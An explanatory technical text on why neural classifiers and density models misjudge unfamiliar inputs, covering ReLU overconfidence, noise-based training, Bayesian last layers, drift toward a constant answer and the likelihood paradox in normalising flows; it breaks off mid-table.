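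Grezes (2023), in *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, tried to get the same fading in a deep network by multiplying each neuron's output by a bell curve around a centre. Among other tests, Grezes gave white noise to networks that recognise spoken words in one-second recordings. When the noise stayed within the numerical range of the training sounds, the ordinary network was often but not always confident. When Grezes widened the range a millionfold, the ordinary network made every prediction with more than 50% confidence. The networks with bell curves all returned null predictions.

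The audio test agrees with the theorem, although its 50% threshold is low for a result about confidence approaching 100%. The bell curves also gave less protection within the normal range. After one further round of training, a converted network still made confident predictions on ordinary white noise, and only longer training removed nearly all of them.

### Pixels have a ceiling

An image can't be scaled up indefinitely, because its pixel values are bounded. If they run from 0 to 1, a photograph with one fully white pixel is already as far along its ray as it can go. If the toy network's ray hit such a limit at a = 5, cat's lead would never exceed 0.5, nor its confidence 62%. The pixels in static lie in the same range as those in a photograph, so static is not far away in the theorem's sense, even though it may look nothing like a photograph.

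Hein and colleagues multiplied all the values in images of random static by a constant and looked for the smallest constant that gave 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Most of the resulting inputs were not valid images because they contained values above 1. When the team reduced those values to 1 to make the images valid, each network still classified at least 98.7% of them with more than 95% confidence.

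That second result is more relevant to images. At the CIFAR-10 median of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the colour values to 1, so the pictures are mostly white with darker specks. The theorem does not guarantee high confidence on them, but the ordinary networks were highly confident almost every time.

### Training on noise: CEDA and ACET

Since repairs to the softmax cannot work everywhere, Hein and colleagues changed the training. Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of every training batch with noise images and penalizes the network's highest class probability on each one. The penalty is smallest when all classes get equal probability. Each noise image started as either random pixels or a training picture with its pixels shuffled. It was then blurred to give it some larger structure and stretched back to full contrast.

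Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) searches around each noise image for the picture that the network classifies most confidently, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3. It then applies the penalty to that picture instead of the noise image. This resembles the retraining against fooling images that failed on LeNet, but ACET runs a new search at every training step rather than once per finished network.

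The table gives the average confidence for two of the four networks. For "noise after search", the team ran a longer search than the one in ACET's training. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Noise | 46.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| MNIST | Noise after search | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| MNIST | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 65.4% | 37.3% | 23.9% |
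| MNIST | Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | 82.1% | 78.7% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Its own test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise after search | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

CEDA removed the networks' high confidence on the kind of noise used in training, but on CIFAR-10 a short search for noise that raised confidence restored almost all of it. ACET kept confidence low under the same search. The networks trained on SVHN and CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern, and neither method changed the error rate on images like the training data by as much as one percentage point.

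Neither remedy helped much with near-OOD pictures. For the CIFAR-10 network tested on CIFAR-100 photographs, FPR95 was 71.5% with plain training and 71.1% with ACET. This is unsurprising, because a photograph of an unfamiliar object has little in common with blurred noise. Outlier exposure, a related method, trains on real photographs instead.

The theorem still applies to ACET, since it also produces a ReLU network, but in most cases ACET's networks became certain only farther from the data. The median constant needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. When the input values were clipped to the valid range, ACET's confidence exceeded 95% on none of the inputs for MNIST or CIFAR-100 and on 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but still on 50.2% for SVHN.

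### Being unsure about the last layer

Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight, while a Bayesian method keeps a distribution over plausible values and averages the predictions they give. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that using a Bayesian method in only the last layer is enough to keep two-class ReLU networks from becoming certain far from their training data.

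Let φ be the features of an input, and give the last layer's weights a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which records how uncertain the weights are. The ordinary logit is μᵀφ. The averaged prediction is approximately the one obtained by replacing it with

z(x) = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

The confidence is then 1/(1 + exp(−|z|)). Far along a ray, the features grow in proportion to distance, and so does the numerator of z. But the variance of the logit, φᵀΣφ, grows with the square of the distance, so its square root also grows in proportion to distance. The ratio z therefore levels off, and the confidence stays below 100%. In effect, the formula gives each input its own temperature, which is higher when the logit is more uncertain.

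If the toy network's two last-layer weights are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance at distance a is 0.25(a² + (a − 2)²), which gives the last column below.

| Distance a | Plain softmax | Temperature 10 | Uncertain last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 95.3% | 57.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| 100 | Over 99.99% | 99.2% | 74.9% |

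The values in the last column approach 75.6% and never exceed it. Kristiadi and colleagues also prove a general upper limit that depends only on μ and Σ. For the toy network this limit is 97.3%, so the proven limit can be much higher than the value the network actually approaches.

The method needs no retraining. It estimates Σ from how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, which took about 23 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network. In the two-class case, the predicted class stays the same because z has the same sign as the original logit. The user must still choose how much uncertainty to assume beforehand, which Kristiadi and colleagues tuned to give high confidence on familiar pictures and low confidence on random noise.

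A network trained to distinguish two of the CIFAR-10 classes had an average confidence of 98.9% on static multiplied by 100. Temperature scaling lowered this only to 97.6%, while the uncertain last layer lowered it to 50.6%, close to the ideal of 50%. The uncertain last layer also lowered confidence on familiar test pictures, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

The proof does not apply to more than two classes, and the results there were mixed. On static multiplied by 2,000, confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4% for the ten-class CIFAR-10 network but stayed at 99.9% for the MNIST network. Adding uncertainty to all the layers of the MNIST network reduced its confidence to 55.6%. The gain was small on valid images, where the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 test photographs from house numbers rose from 95.8% to 96.4%.

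*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), a sequel, removed the confidence that remained far from the training data. Its method adds a second source of uncertainty whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The denominator then outgrows the numerator, z falls to zero, and all the classes become equally likely. This guarantee also covers more than two classes, and the added uncertainty has almost no effect near the training data.

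Some inputs, such as time, grow without limit. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predict the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan, the date and the patient's history. They trained on records from 2005 to 2008 and tested on records of some of the same patients from 2016 onwards. They show that a ReLU classifier becomes overconfident about dates far outside the training range, and that an uncertain last layer reduces the problem and improves long-term predictions. The later test sets contain only 103 observations in all.

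### Straight lines in regression

A regression network outputs a quantity, such as a person's age, with no softmax to turn it into a confidence, so its linear rule is visible directly in the output. Because a ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, its output along any ray eventually follows a straight line, but possibly only very far out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how soon the straight line begins. For a two-layer ReLU network in an idealised setting, with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps, they proved that the slope along any ray approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the distance.

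In their experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions began to follow a straight line almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. Lines fitted to the predictions there always had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means a perfect fit. These predictions were right only if the true relationship was also straight along the ray. A network that has learned x² between 0 and 2 and keeps its final slope of about 4 would predict about 36 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100.

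A network can extrapolate badly even when the true relationship is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that their idealised network learns such a relationship everywhere, given enough data, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, or allowed some inputs only one sign, the errors outside the training range were much larger. The training pictures in the two-pixel problem don't cover every direction either, because they all lie on a single line.

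### Other activations and normalisation

Many newer networks replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that behaves like ReLU for large inputs. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results apply to these networks. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens out on the other, but Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network of them and found that its error grew on both sides. A network can contain units that grow in opposite directions, so the flat side of one does not cancel the growth of another.

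Tanh units level off at −1 and 1, so a tanh classifier's logits stay bounded and its confidence cannot reach 100%, though it may level off just below that. In Xu and colleagues' regression tests, tanh networks extrapolated well only when the target was a tanh curve.

Layer normalisation has a similar effect on the size of the outputs. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by a thousand doesn't change the result. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its output, averaged over random starting weights, bounded. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The guarantee also depends on gradient descent, because other weights that fit the training data equally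 well can still give arbitrarily large outputs.

Ordinary-sized networks behaved as the theory predicts. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural measurement of proteins with a small surface area, then tested them on proteins with a larger one. On the larger proteins, R² was 0.50 with one normalisation step and 0.31 without it, although the networks performed almost equally well on small proteins. Bounding the outputs helped here because the extreme predictions were wrong, but it would cause errors where the true relationship keeps rising.

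Transformers normally contain many normalisation steps. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that relates its inputs to one another, without normalisation. As one input number grows, the layer's output approaches a straight line, much as in a ReLU network. Normalisation limits how much each layer can add, and *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) derives a bound on the total for transformers whose starting values are bounded.

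Bounding the logits does little to prevent overconfidence, however. With two classes, a logit lead of 8 already gives the leading class a probability of 99.97%. ViT-B/16 normalises its values in every layer, which bounds its logits, but it was still the easiest of the three networks to fool with static.

Ziomek and colleagues also point out that when inputs have very many dimensions, the growth may start only at larger input sizes. Their theory suggests that a ReLU network's output can then stay nearly constant over a wide range of moderate-sized inputs, which may include most unfamiliar inputs.

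## Why many networks drift toward a constant answer

In a 2023 paper, Kang and colleagues argue that networks often give nearly the same answer to a wide range of unfamiliar inputs, and that this answer is often predictable. They found that as pictures become less like the training data, predictions tend to move towards the answer a model would give if it could not see the picture. This challenges the view that networks extrapolate erratically and with high confidence.

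### The best answer without a picture

Kang and colleagues call this answer the optimal constant solution (OCS). It is the fixed output c with the lowest average training loss:

c* = the c that minimises (1/N) × (ℓ(c, y₁) + … + ℓ(c, y_N))

The pictures do not appear in this formula, so the OCS depends only on the labels and the loss function.

Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For this loss, the optimal constant solution (OCS) gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. With ten equally common classes, that is 10% each, and the average loss is ln 10, or about 2.30. If 70% of the training pictures show cats and 30% show dogs, always giving cat the probability q produces an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61, compared with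 0.69 for an even split.

A classifier that reverts to the OCS can still be confident. If 99% of its training scans were healthy, the OCS assigns 99% probability to "healthy".

For squared error, the OCS is the average label. Some networks predict a bell curve instead of a single number, and for these the OCS is the curve with the mean and variance of all the training labels. If the training faces belong to people aged 20, 40 and 60, that curve has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of about 16 years. A network should usually predict a narrower curve for a face like those in its training data.

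### Measuring the drift

The experiments used seven image datasets and one dataset of Amazon reviews. The image networks were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, and the review network was a transformer. The team tested them on data unlike their training data, such as corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, drawings of ImageNet classes, skin images from another country and blurred faces. The three losses used were cross-entropy, squared error and a loss for predictions in the form of bell curves.

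Kang and colleagues scored how far each test set had shifted from the training data by training a simple classifier to tell the two apart. For images, this classifier used the features of a separate ImageNet network. The score is the average probability the classifier gives to the correct source for the test examples. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

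They measured the distance between a predicted distribution p and the OCS c by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a classifier is

p₁ ln(p₁/c₁) + … + p_K ln(p_K/c_K)

With ten balanced classes, the KL divergence of the prediction from the optimal constant solution (OCS) is 2.30 when the network gives 100% to one class, 0.63 when it gives 55% to one class and 5% to each of the others, and 0 when it gives 10% to every class. For networks trained with squared error, the measure is the squared distance to the OCS instead.

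As the shift score rose, the average distance between the networks' predictions and the optimal constant solution (OCS) fell. The trend held fairly consistently across the datasets, losses and architectures, with five training runs for each.

Kang and colleagues note a flaw in the shift score. A test set of only the black dogs from a varied training set would score high because it is easy to tell from the whole, although the network should handle it well. The reviews are also weaker evidence than the images. To make the shift larger, the team kept only reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the average closer to the OCS. None of the eight main comparisons used pure static or blank frames.

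In ordinary classification, drift toward the optimal constant solution (OCS) could also result from all the logits shrinking towards zero. Softmax would then give equal probabilities, which is the OCS for balanced classes. Networks that predict bell curves provide evidence against this explanation. If their outputs were shrinking, the predicted variance would shrink too, but it rose as the inputs became less like the training data, as reversion to the OCS requires.

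### How the signal fades

Kang and colleagues propose that a network's trained weights respond mainly to a few directions in feature space, the ones along which the features of familiar pictures lie. The features of an unfamiliar picture overlap less with those directions, so less of the signal gets through each layer. The answer then depends increasingly on the biases, which are fixed offsets in each layer that are the same for every picture.

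For example, a last layer might receive two features, u and v, and compute the cat score minus the dog score as 2u + 0.85. The weight on v is zero because v never helped separate cats from dogs.

| Features (u, v) | Cat's lead | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cat (2, 0) | 4.85 | 99.2% |
| Familiar dog (−2, 0) | −3.15 | 4.1% |
| Partly unfamiliar (0.5, 1.94) | 1.85 | 86.4% |
| Wholly unfamiliar (0, 2) | 0.85 | 70% |

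All four feature vectors have a length of about 2. For the last one, only the bias is left, which gives a lead of 0.85. That lead corresponds to a 70/30 split, so the result is 70%, as in the earlier example.

The team tested each step of this explanation on rotated MNIST digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images. As the rotation or noise increased, the product of weights and features in the later layers shrank, and so did the share of the features lying along the weights' main directions. The team also computed what each network would return if its features at a late layer were all zero, leaving only the biases. The result was close to the OCS for both cross-entropy and squared error.

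The shrinking and the loss of overlap also appeared in an ImageNet network tested on drawings and other renditions. Trends were similar in networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation (which rescales values using averages over many pictures), and with neither.

### What the theory proves

Kang and colleagues also analysed a simplified case with two classes, inputs of length at most 1, and a deep ReLU network without biases, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier mathematical work shows that such training favours networks that separate the classes with the smallest possible weights. If the network is deep and wide enough, each weight matrix then comes close to rank one, so it responds almost entirely to a single direction in its input.

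A familiar input must produce sizeable features in every layer, since otherwise the network could not separate the classes. For an unfamiliar input, the proof limits the size of the final output if the features at any one layer miss that layer's preferred direction. The limit in the published theorem includes a leftover term that does not vanish as the network gets deeper, so the theorem as stated does not show that the output becomes small. An intermediate line of the proof has a tighter leftover term that does vanish.

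Kang and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that unfamiliar inputs fail to align with the preferred directions. Their reason is that training never adjusts the network on such inputs, and their measurements support the assumption.

A separate result covers networks whose only bias is in the last layer. Training makes that bias proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. If equal numbers of these examples come from each class, the bias is zero and the constant answer is 50/50. The bias approximates the optimal constant solution (OCS) only if these examples have roughly the same class proportions as the whole training set.

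A similar idea appears in work on models that read a table's labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) derive that all rows far enough from the labelled ones get the same prediction, under an assumption they call an idealisation. Their main theorem, about detecting shifts away from the familiar data, also applies only very far from that data, and its condition did not hold on any of ten benchmarks with realistic shifts.

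### Using the constant to abstain

If the OCS is a cautious answer, a network that reverts to it becomes cautious without a separate detector. Kang and colleagues tested this on a task where naming the right class earns 1 point, naming a wrong class loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. They trained a network to predict each option's reward from the picture, then chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

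With ten balanced classes, always naming the same class is right one time in ten, so its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The OCS is therefore −3.5 for each of the ten classes and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to it abstains. When the team added noise to pictures of cars, the predicted rewards approached these values, and the network abstained more often. If the outputs had simply shrunk, the predictions for the classes would have approached 0 instead of −3.5.

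An ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures does not default to abstaining. Abstaining is never the correct label during training, so the classifier's OCS is 10% for each class, and it still predicts one of them.

The team compared the two on CIFAR-10, on a set of household objects in different styles, and on two ImageNet-based sets whose test pictures show new subtypes of the known classes. Both earned similar rewards on familiar data. As the test data became less like the training data, the reward predictor abstained more often and its advantage in reward grew. Its rewards were fairly close to those of an ideal policy that the team had calibrated on the unfamiliar data.

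The comparison favors the reward predictor because the ordinary classifier could not abstain. Naming a class gives a positive reward on average when its probability p satisfies p − 4(1 − p) > 0, or p > 80%. A fairer comparison would have used the same classifier with an 80% confidence threshold and no access to the unfamiliar data. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably not the best available, and that they wanted to show how much the choice of loss matters.

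The method also depends on how common each class is. With a 70/30 split, always predicting the more common class scores −0.5 on average, so abstaining is still the better default. With a 90/10 split, it scores +0.5, so a network that reverts to the optimal constant solution (OCS) predicts that class for every input unlike its training data.

Developers can also choose a language model's default answer. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) examines fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller set of examples, some of which involve concepts the model does not know. When the fine-tuned model makes things up in reply to an unfamiliar question, its answers tend to resemble the responses paired with those unfamiliar examples. Developers can therefore change how the model answers unfamiliar questions in general by changing those responses, for instance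 to "I don't know". This default comes from the unfamiliar examples, whereas the OCS is an average over all training examples.

### Noise that makes faces look older

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which a network's answers moved away from the optimal constant solution (OCS) as inputs became less like the training data. In one, they altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. The network's answers to the altered digits were farther from the OCS than its answers to ordinary digits, and the features were larger in every layer. This is probably because the method pushes the image towards directions to which the weights respond strongly.

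The second case, which needed no search, was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Its predictions moved towards the OCS when the team blurred the pictures, but away from it when they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. As the noise increased, the features grew and the predicted ages rose. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. They did not test this, but it fits both results, since blur removes texture and impulse noise adds it.

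### Missing familiar features

The familiarity hypothesis, from 2022, holds that classifiers respond mainly to the absence of familiar features in an unknown object, rather than to anything new in it. Many features have a high value when a certain pattern, such as fur or a wheel, is present. An unknown object activates fewer of these features, so the logits of the known classes tend to be lower.

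Counting active features supports this explanation. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, about ten features exceed 1 for a picture of a known class, compared with about six for a picture from the other four classes. Across unfamiliar photographs, most of the variation in the largest logit comes from features that also weaken when someone blurs the main object in a familiar photograph.

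If the hypothesis is right, networks should make two kinds of mistake. A familiar object that is mostly hidden should look unfamiliar to the network, because its features are missing too. Blurring the known objects in one set of photographs lowered the AUROC for telling them from unknown objects from 67% to 54%, which is little better than guessing. The network should make the opposite mistake when a picture contains a known object next to an unknown one. The known object supplies all the usual features, so the largest logit stays high and the network misses the unknown object.

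More varied training should make unknown classes easier to detect, because the network learns more features that an unfamiliar image can lack. For a network trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes, the largest logit separated these from ten unknown classes with an AUROC of 76%. Adding 80 other classes to the training data raised the AUROC to 89%.

The hypothesis also fits the fooling images, such as the evolved "baseball", which contain the familiar features that most unfamiliar pictures lack. If Kang and colleagues are right about wrinkles, impulse noise likewise supplies familiar features of old age.

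However, *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that unfamiliar pictures do not have smaller features in every network, and notes that an earlier paper had based this pattern mostly on simple, heavily over-trained networks. In SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the length of the feature vector varied strongly among familiar pictures, both between and within classes. Many unfamiliar pictures did have fairly short feature vectors, but so did some familiar ones. Black and single-colour images often produce small features because they contain little variation, and some detectors based on distances between features miss them for this reason.

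### How both results can be true

A drift towards the OCS need not contradict the ReLU theorem. Under the theorem, confidence approaches 100% along almost every ray as inputs grow without limit, but Kang and colleagues tested inputs of ordinary size.

The network in their proof can give either a near-constant answer or a highly confident one. Because it has no biases, multiplying its input by 200 multiplies its output by 200. Suppose an unfamiliar picture overlaps so little with the weights that one class's output exceeds the other's by only 0.05. The network's confidence is then 51%, close to the OCS for two balanced classes. Making every pixel 200 times brighter would raise the difference to 10 and the confidence to over 99.99%, but the result would not be a valid image.

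The two lines of work also measure different things. Kang and colleagues average over whole test sets, whereas the other work searches for the worst case. Hein and colleagues did both. Their house-number network had an average confidence of 98% on its own test pictures and 72% or 73% on four sets of other photographs and on smooth noise. When they searched near each noise image for the worst case, the average rose to 100%.

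Those averages also show that the drift can be incomplete. When nobody had searched for bad cases, all four of their ordinary networks were less confident on each set of unfamiliar pictures than on their own test set. But 72% is far above the OCS of a ten-class network, which is about 10% if the classes are balanced. The strangest pictures did not always come closest to the OCS. The CIFAR-10 network was more confident on smooth noise (82.5%) than on photographs of classrooms (73.8%), and brightened static got near-certain answers even after clipping.

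The labels that ImageNet networks give to static are consistent with a partial drift toward a constant answer. One network labeled static "chain mail" almost every time, as expected if its output were nearly constant. With 1,000 balanced classes, the OCS gives each class only 0.1%, so a tiny remaining bias toward one class would be enough to rank it first every time. This evidence is only suggestive, though, without knowing the network's confidence.

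Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of network. They expect outputs to grow without limit in regression networks with few inputs and no normalisation. In classifiers, they argue, softmax keeps the output within bounds, normalisation limits the features, and with many inputs, a picture far from the training data can leave the output determined by little more than the biases. The limited size of the inputs and their poor overlap with the weights explain more than softmax or normalisation does. Softmax cannot be the whole explanation, because its bounds allow 100% for one class as well as 10% for each, and normalisation is not essential, because Kang and colleagues saw the features shrink without it.

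A network's output can also level off at a constant other than the optimal constant solution (OCS). Rocha and colleagues trained a small network of sigmoid units, which flatten out in both directions, to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. Outside this range, its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. If the training points are evenly spread, the OCS for squared error is 3, the average of x² over the range. They also trained 15 GELU networks. The output of 14 grew on both sides, but in the other network, every unit switched off as x became very negative, and the output returned to the bias.

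Rocha and colleagues consider drift towards a constant more dangerous in one respect than unlimited growth, because users are less likely to question a plausible value. For example, given a badly blurred face, an age estimator trained with squared error might return the average age of its training faces. The user would notice the error if the estimator returned 900, but the average is an ordinary-looking number and comes with no measure of uncertainty.

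## Density models that rate unfamiliar images as more likely

A density model learns from unlabeled images to estimate how probable a new image is. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed using such models to flag improbable inputs, on which a classifier's answer shouldn't be trusted. By 2018, density models were good enough to try this on photographs, but Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the models often gave unfamiliar images a higher probability than images of the kind they were trained on.

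### Normalising flows and bits per dimension

Most of these models estimate a density, which is probability per unit of volume. Researchers call the density at an image that image's likelihood.

A normalising flow computes this value exactly. It is a reversible network f that turns a picture x into a vector z with the same number of entries. Training makes the vectors for the training pictures resemble Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, known as a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood of a picture is

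log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

The first term is the Gaussian's log-density at z. The second is the volume term, which measures how much f stretches the space around x (J is the matrix of f's slopes). Suppose a picture has only one pixel and f doubles all distances. An interval of width 0.1 around x then maps to an interval of width 0.2 around z. Both intervals hold the same probability, so the density at x is twice the density at z.

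Researchers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the picture. A lower value means the model rates the picture as more likely. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, so a model that treated all pictures as equally likely would give every picture 8 bits per dimension.

### House numbers above photographs

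Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Its own test photographs | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform mid-grey | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random static | 15.773 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Its own test pictures | 2.958 |
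| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.833 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Uniform black | 0.339 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random static | 8.686 |

The gap between the photographs and the house numbers is 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. A typical house number is therefore about 2^3,300 times as likely under the model as a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on. The whole range of likelihoods was higher for the house numbers (SVHN), so a few odd pictures could not have caused the gap.

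The flow could easily have rejected random noise, which classifiers often label with high confidence. But a detector that rejects images the flow rates as unlikely would accept a blank image more readily than any real photograph.

The reversal also occurred in a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and in a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs it. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, gave SVHN a higher likelihood than the portraits. A Glow trained on ImageNet gave SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 higher likelihoods than ImageNet, though the margin was smaller for the two CIFAR sets. Averaging five Glow models barely changed the result, and stopping training early would not have helped either.

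The problem disappeared when Nalisnick and colleagues swapped the training and test datasets. A Glow model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than SVHN images, and one trained on MNIST gave images of clothing a lower likelihood than images of digits.

### The densest point is far from every sample

High density does not mean that a model often produces such pictures. In a standard Gaussian with d = 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR picture, the log-density at z is

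log p(z) = −(d/2) ln(2π) − ‖z‖²/2

The density of a standard Gaussian over 3,072-dimensional vectors z is highest at the all-zero point, where ‖z‖² is 0. For a random sample, ‖z‖² is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so it is about 3,072. The log-density at the all-zero point is therefore about 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher than at a typical sample, or 0.72 bits per dimension. Yet samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units from that point, almost all of them between 53 and 58, because the much larger volume at that distance more than makes up for the lower density.

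Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a test based on this fact in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). The typical set of a distribution contains the samples whose −log p(x) is close to its average, H. For a single picture, the test computes

T(x) = |−log p(x) − H|

with H estimated from the training pictures, and rejects the picture if T is large. House numbers would then fail because they are too likely.

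Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tried a simple two-sided test of this kind in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. On SVHN, it raised the AUROC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 from 8.3% to 84.5%. On CelebA, it lowered the AUROC from 62.1% to 45.8%, because the faces' likelihoods are close to those of the training photographs. Serrà and colleagues also quote an AUROC of only 42.0% on SVHN for the original test with pairs of pictures. That figure is hard to reconcile with 84.5%, since the two tests use nearly the same score.

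The original test works best on batches. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also uses batches, with a richer set of statistics than a single likelihood. However, users can rarely assume that a batch is entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable long sequence is all heads, but typical sequences have about 75% heads. Replacing one sequence in the typical set with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size and slightly raises its total probability. The typical set's small size and high probability are therefore no reason to reject the all-heads sequence and accept the one it replaced.

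### Low variance

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that its pixels have about the same average values but vary less. If a model's density falls in every direction from the average picture, less varied data lie closer to the peak. In the Gaussian example, pictures with variance 0.8 per value instead of 1 would gain 0.1 nats per value on average, or 307 nats in total.

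They derived this result for a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every picture. To a second-order approximation, SVHN's average lead in log-likelihood is

(1/2σ²) × (12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²)

where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian, each α depends on the model's weights, and the three numbers are the differences in variance between the datasets in red, green and blue. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts that SVHN will never come out behind, whatever the weights. The explanation also predicts that moving all pixels towards mid-grey should make pictures more likely, and it did.

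Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found strong evidence against this explanation for ordinary Glow models. When they added faint noise to the SVHN pictures, the likelihoods fell below those of CIFAR-10, although the pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. (They give the noise variance as 0.0064, but the reported change fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels.) The result does not contradict the formula for the constant-volume version, because the volume term varies in an ordinary Glow.

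In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) counters this problem by adding more noise to an image the less it resembles a stored set of training images, which lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar images most. The method still works when the flow receives only noise in place of the image. This suggests that much of the detection comes from the comparison with the stored images rather than from the flow's density.

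### Simple pictures

Serrà and colleagues argue that an image's simplicity is the main influence on its likelihood. A PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10 gave single-colour images an average of 0.25 bits per dimension (lower means more likely), MNIST digits 0.55, SVHN 1.19, CIFAR-10 test photographs 2.21, CelebA faces 2.42 and static 8.22. To vary complexity alone, they averaged static over larger and larger blocks until only one colour was left. The likelihood under a Glow model rose as the blocks grew.

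An image's complexity can be measured by its size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96. Compressed size alone had an AUROC of 7.7% for detecting SVHN, about as bad as the Glow likelihood.

Their repair subtracts the complexity:

S(x) = −(1/d) log₂ p(x) − L(x)

L(x) is the compressed size in bits divided by d, the number of values. A high S marks a picture as unfamiliar. If a picture of a house number takes 2.4 bits per value under the model and 1.5 under the compressor, S is 0.9. A familiar photograph that takes 3.5 bits under the model and 4.5 under the compressor has an S of −1. The compressor acts as a general-purpose density model, and S measures how much better or worse the trained model predicts the picture than the compressor does.

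The table gives AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test pictures | Likelihood | Two-sided test | Complexity-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 2.4% | 96.3% | 100% |
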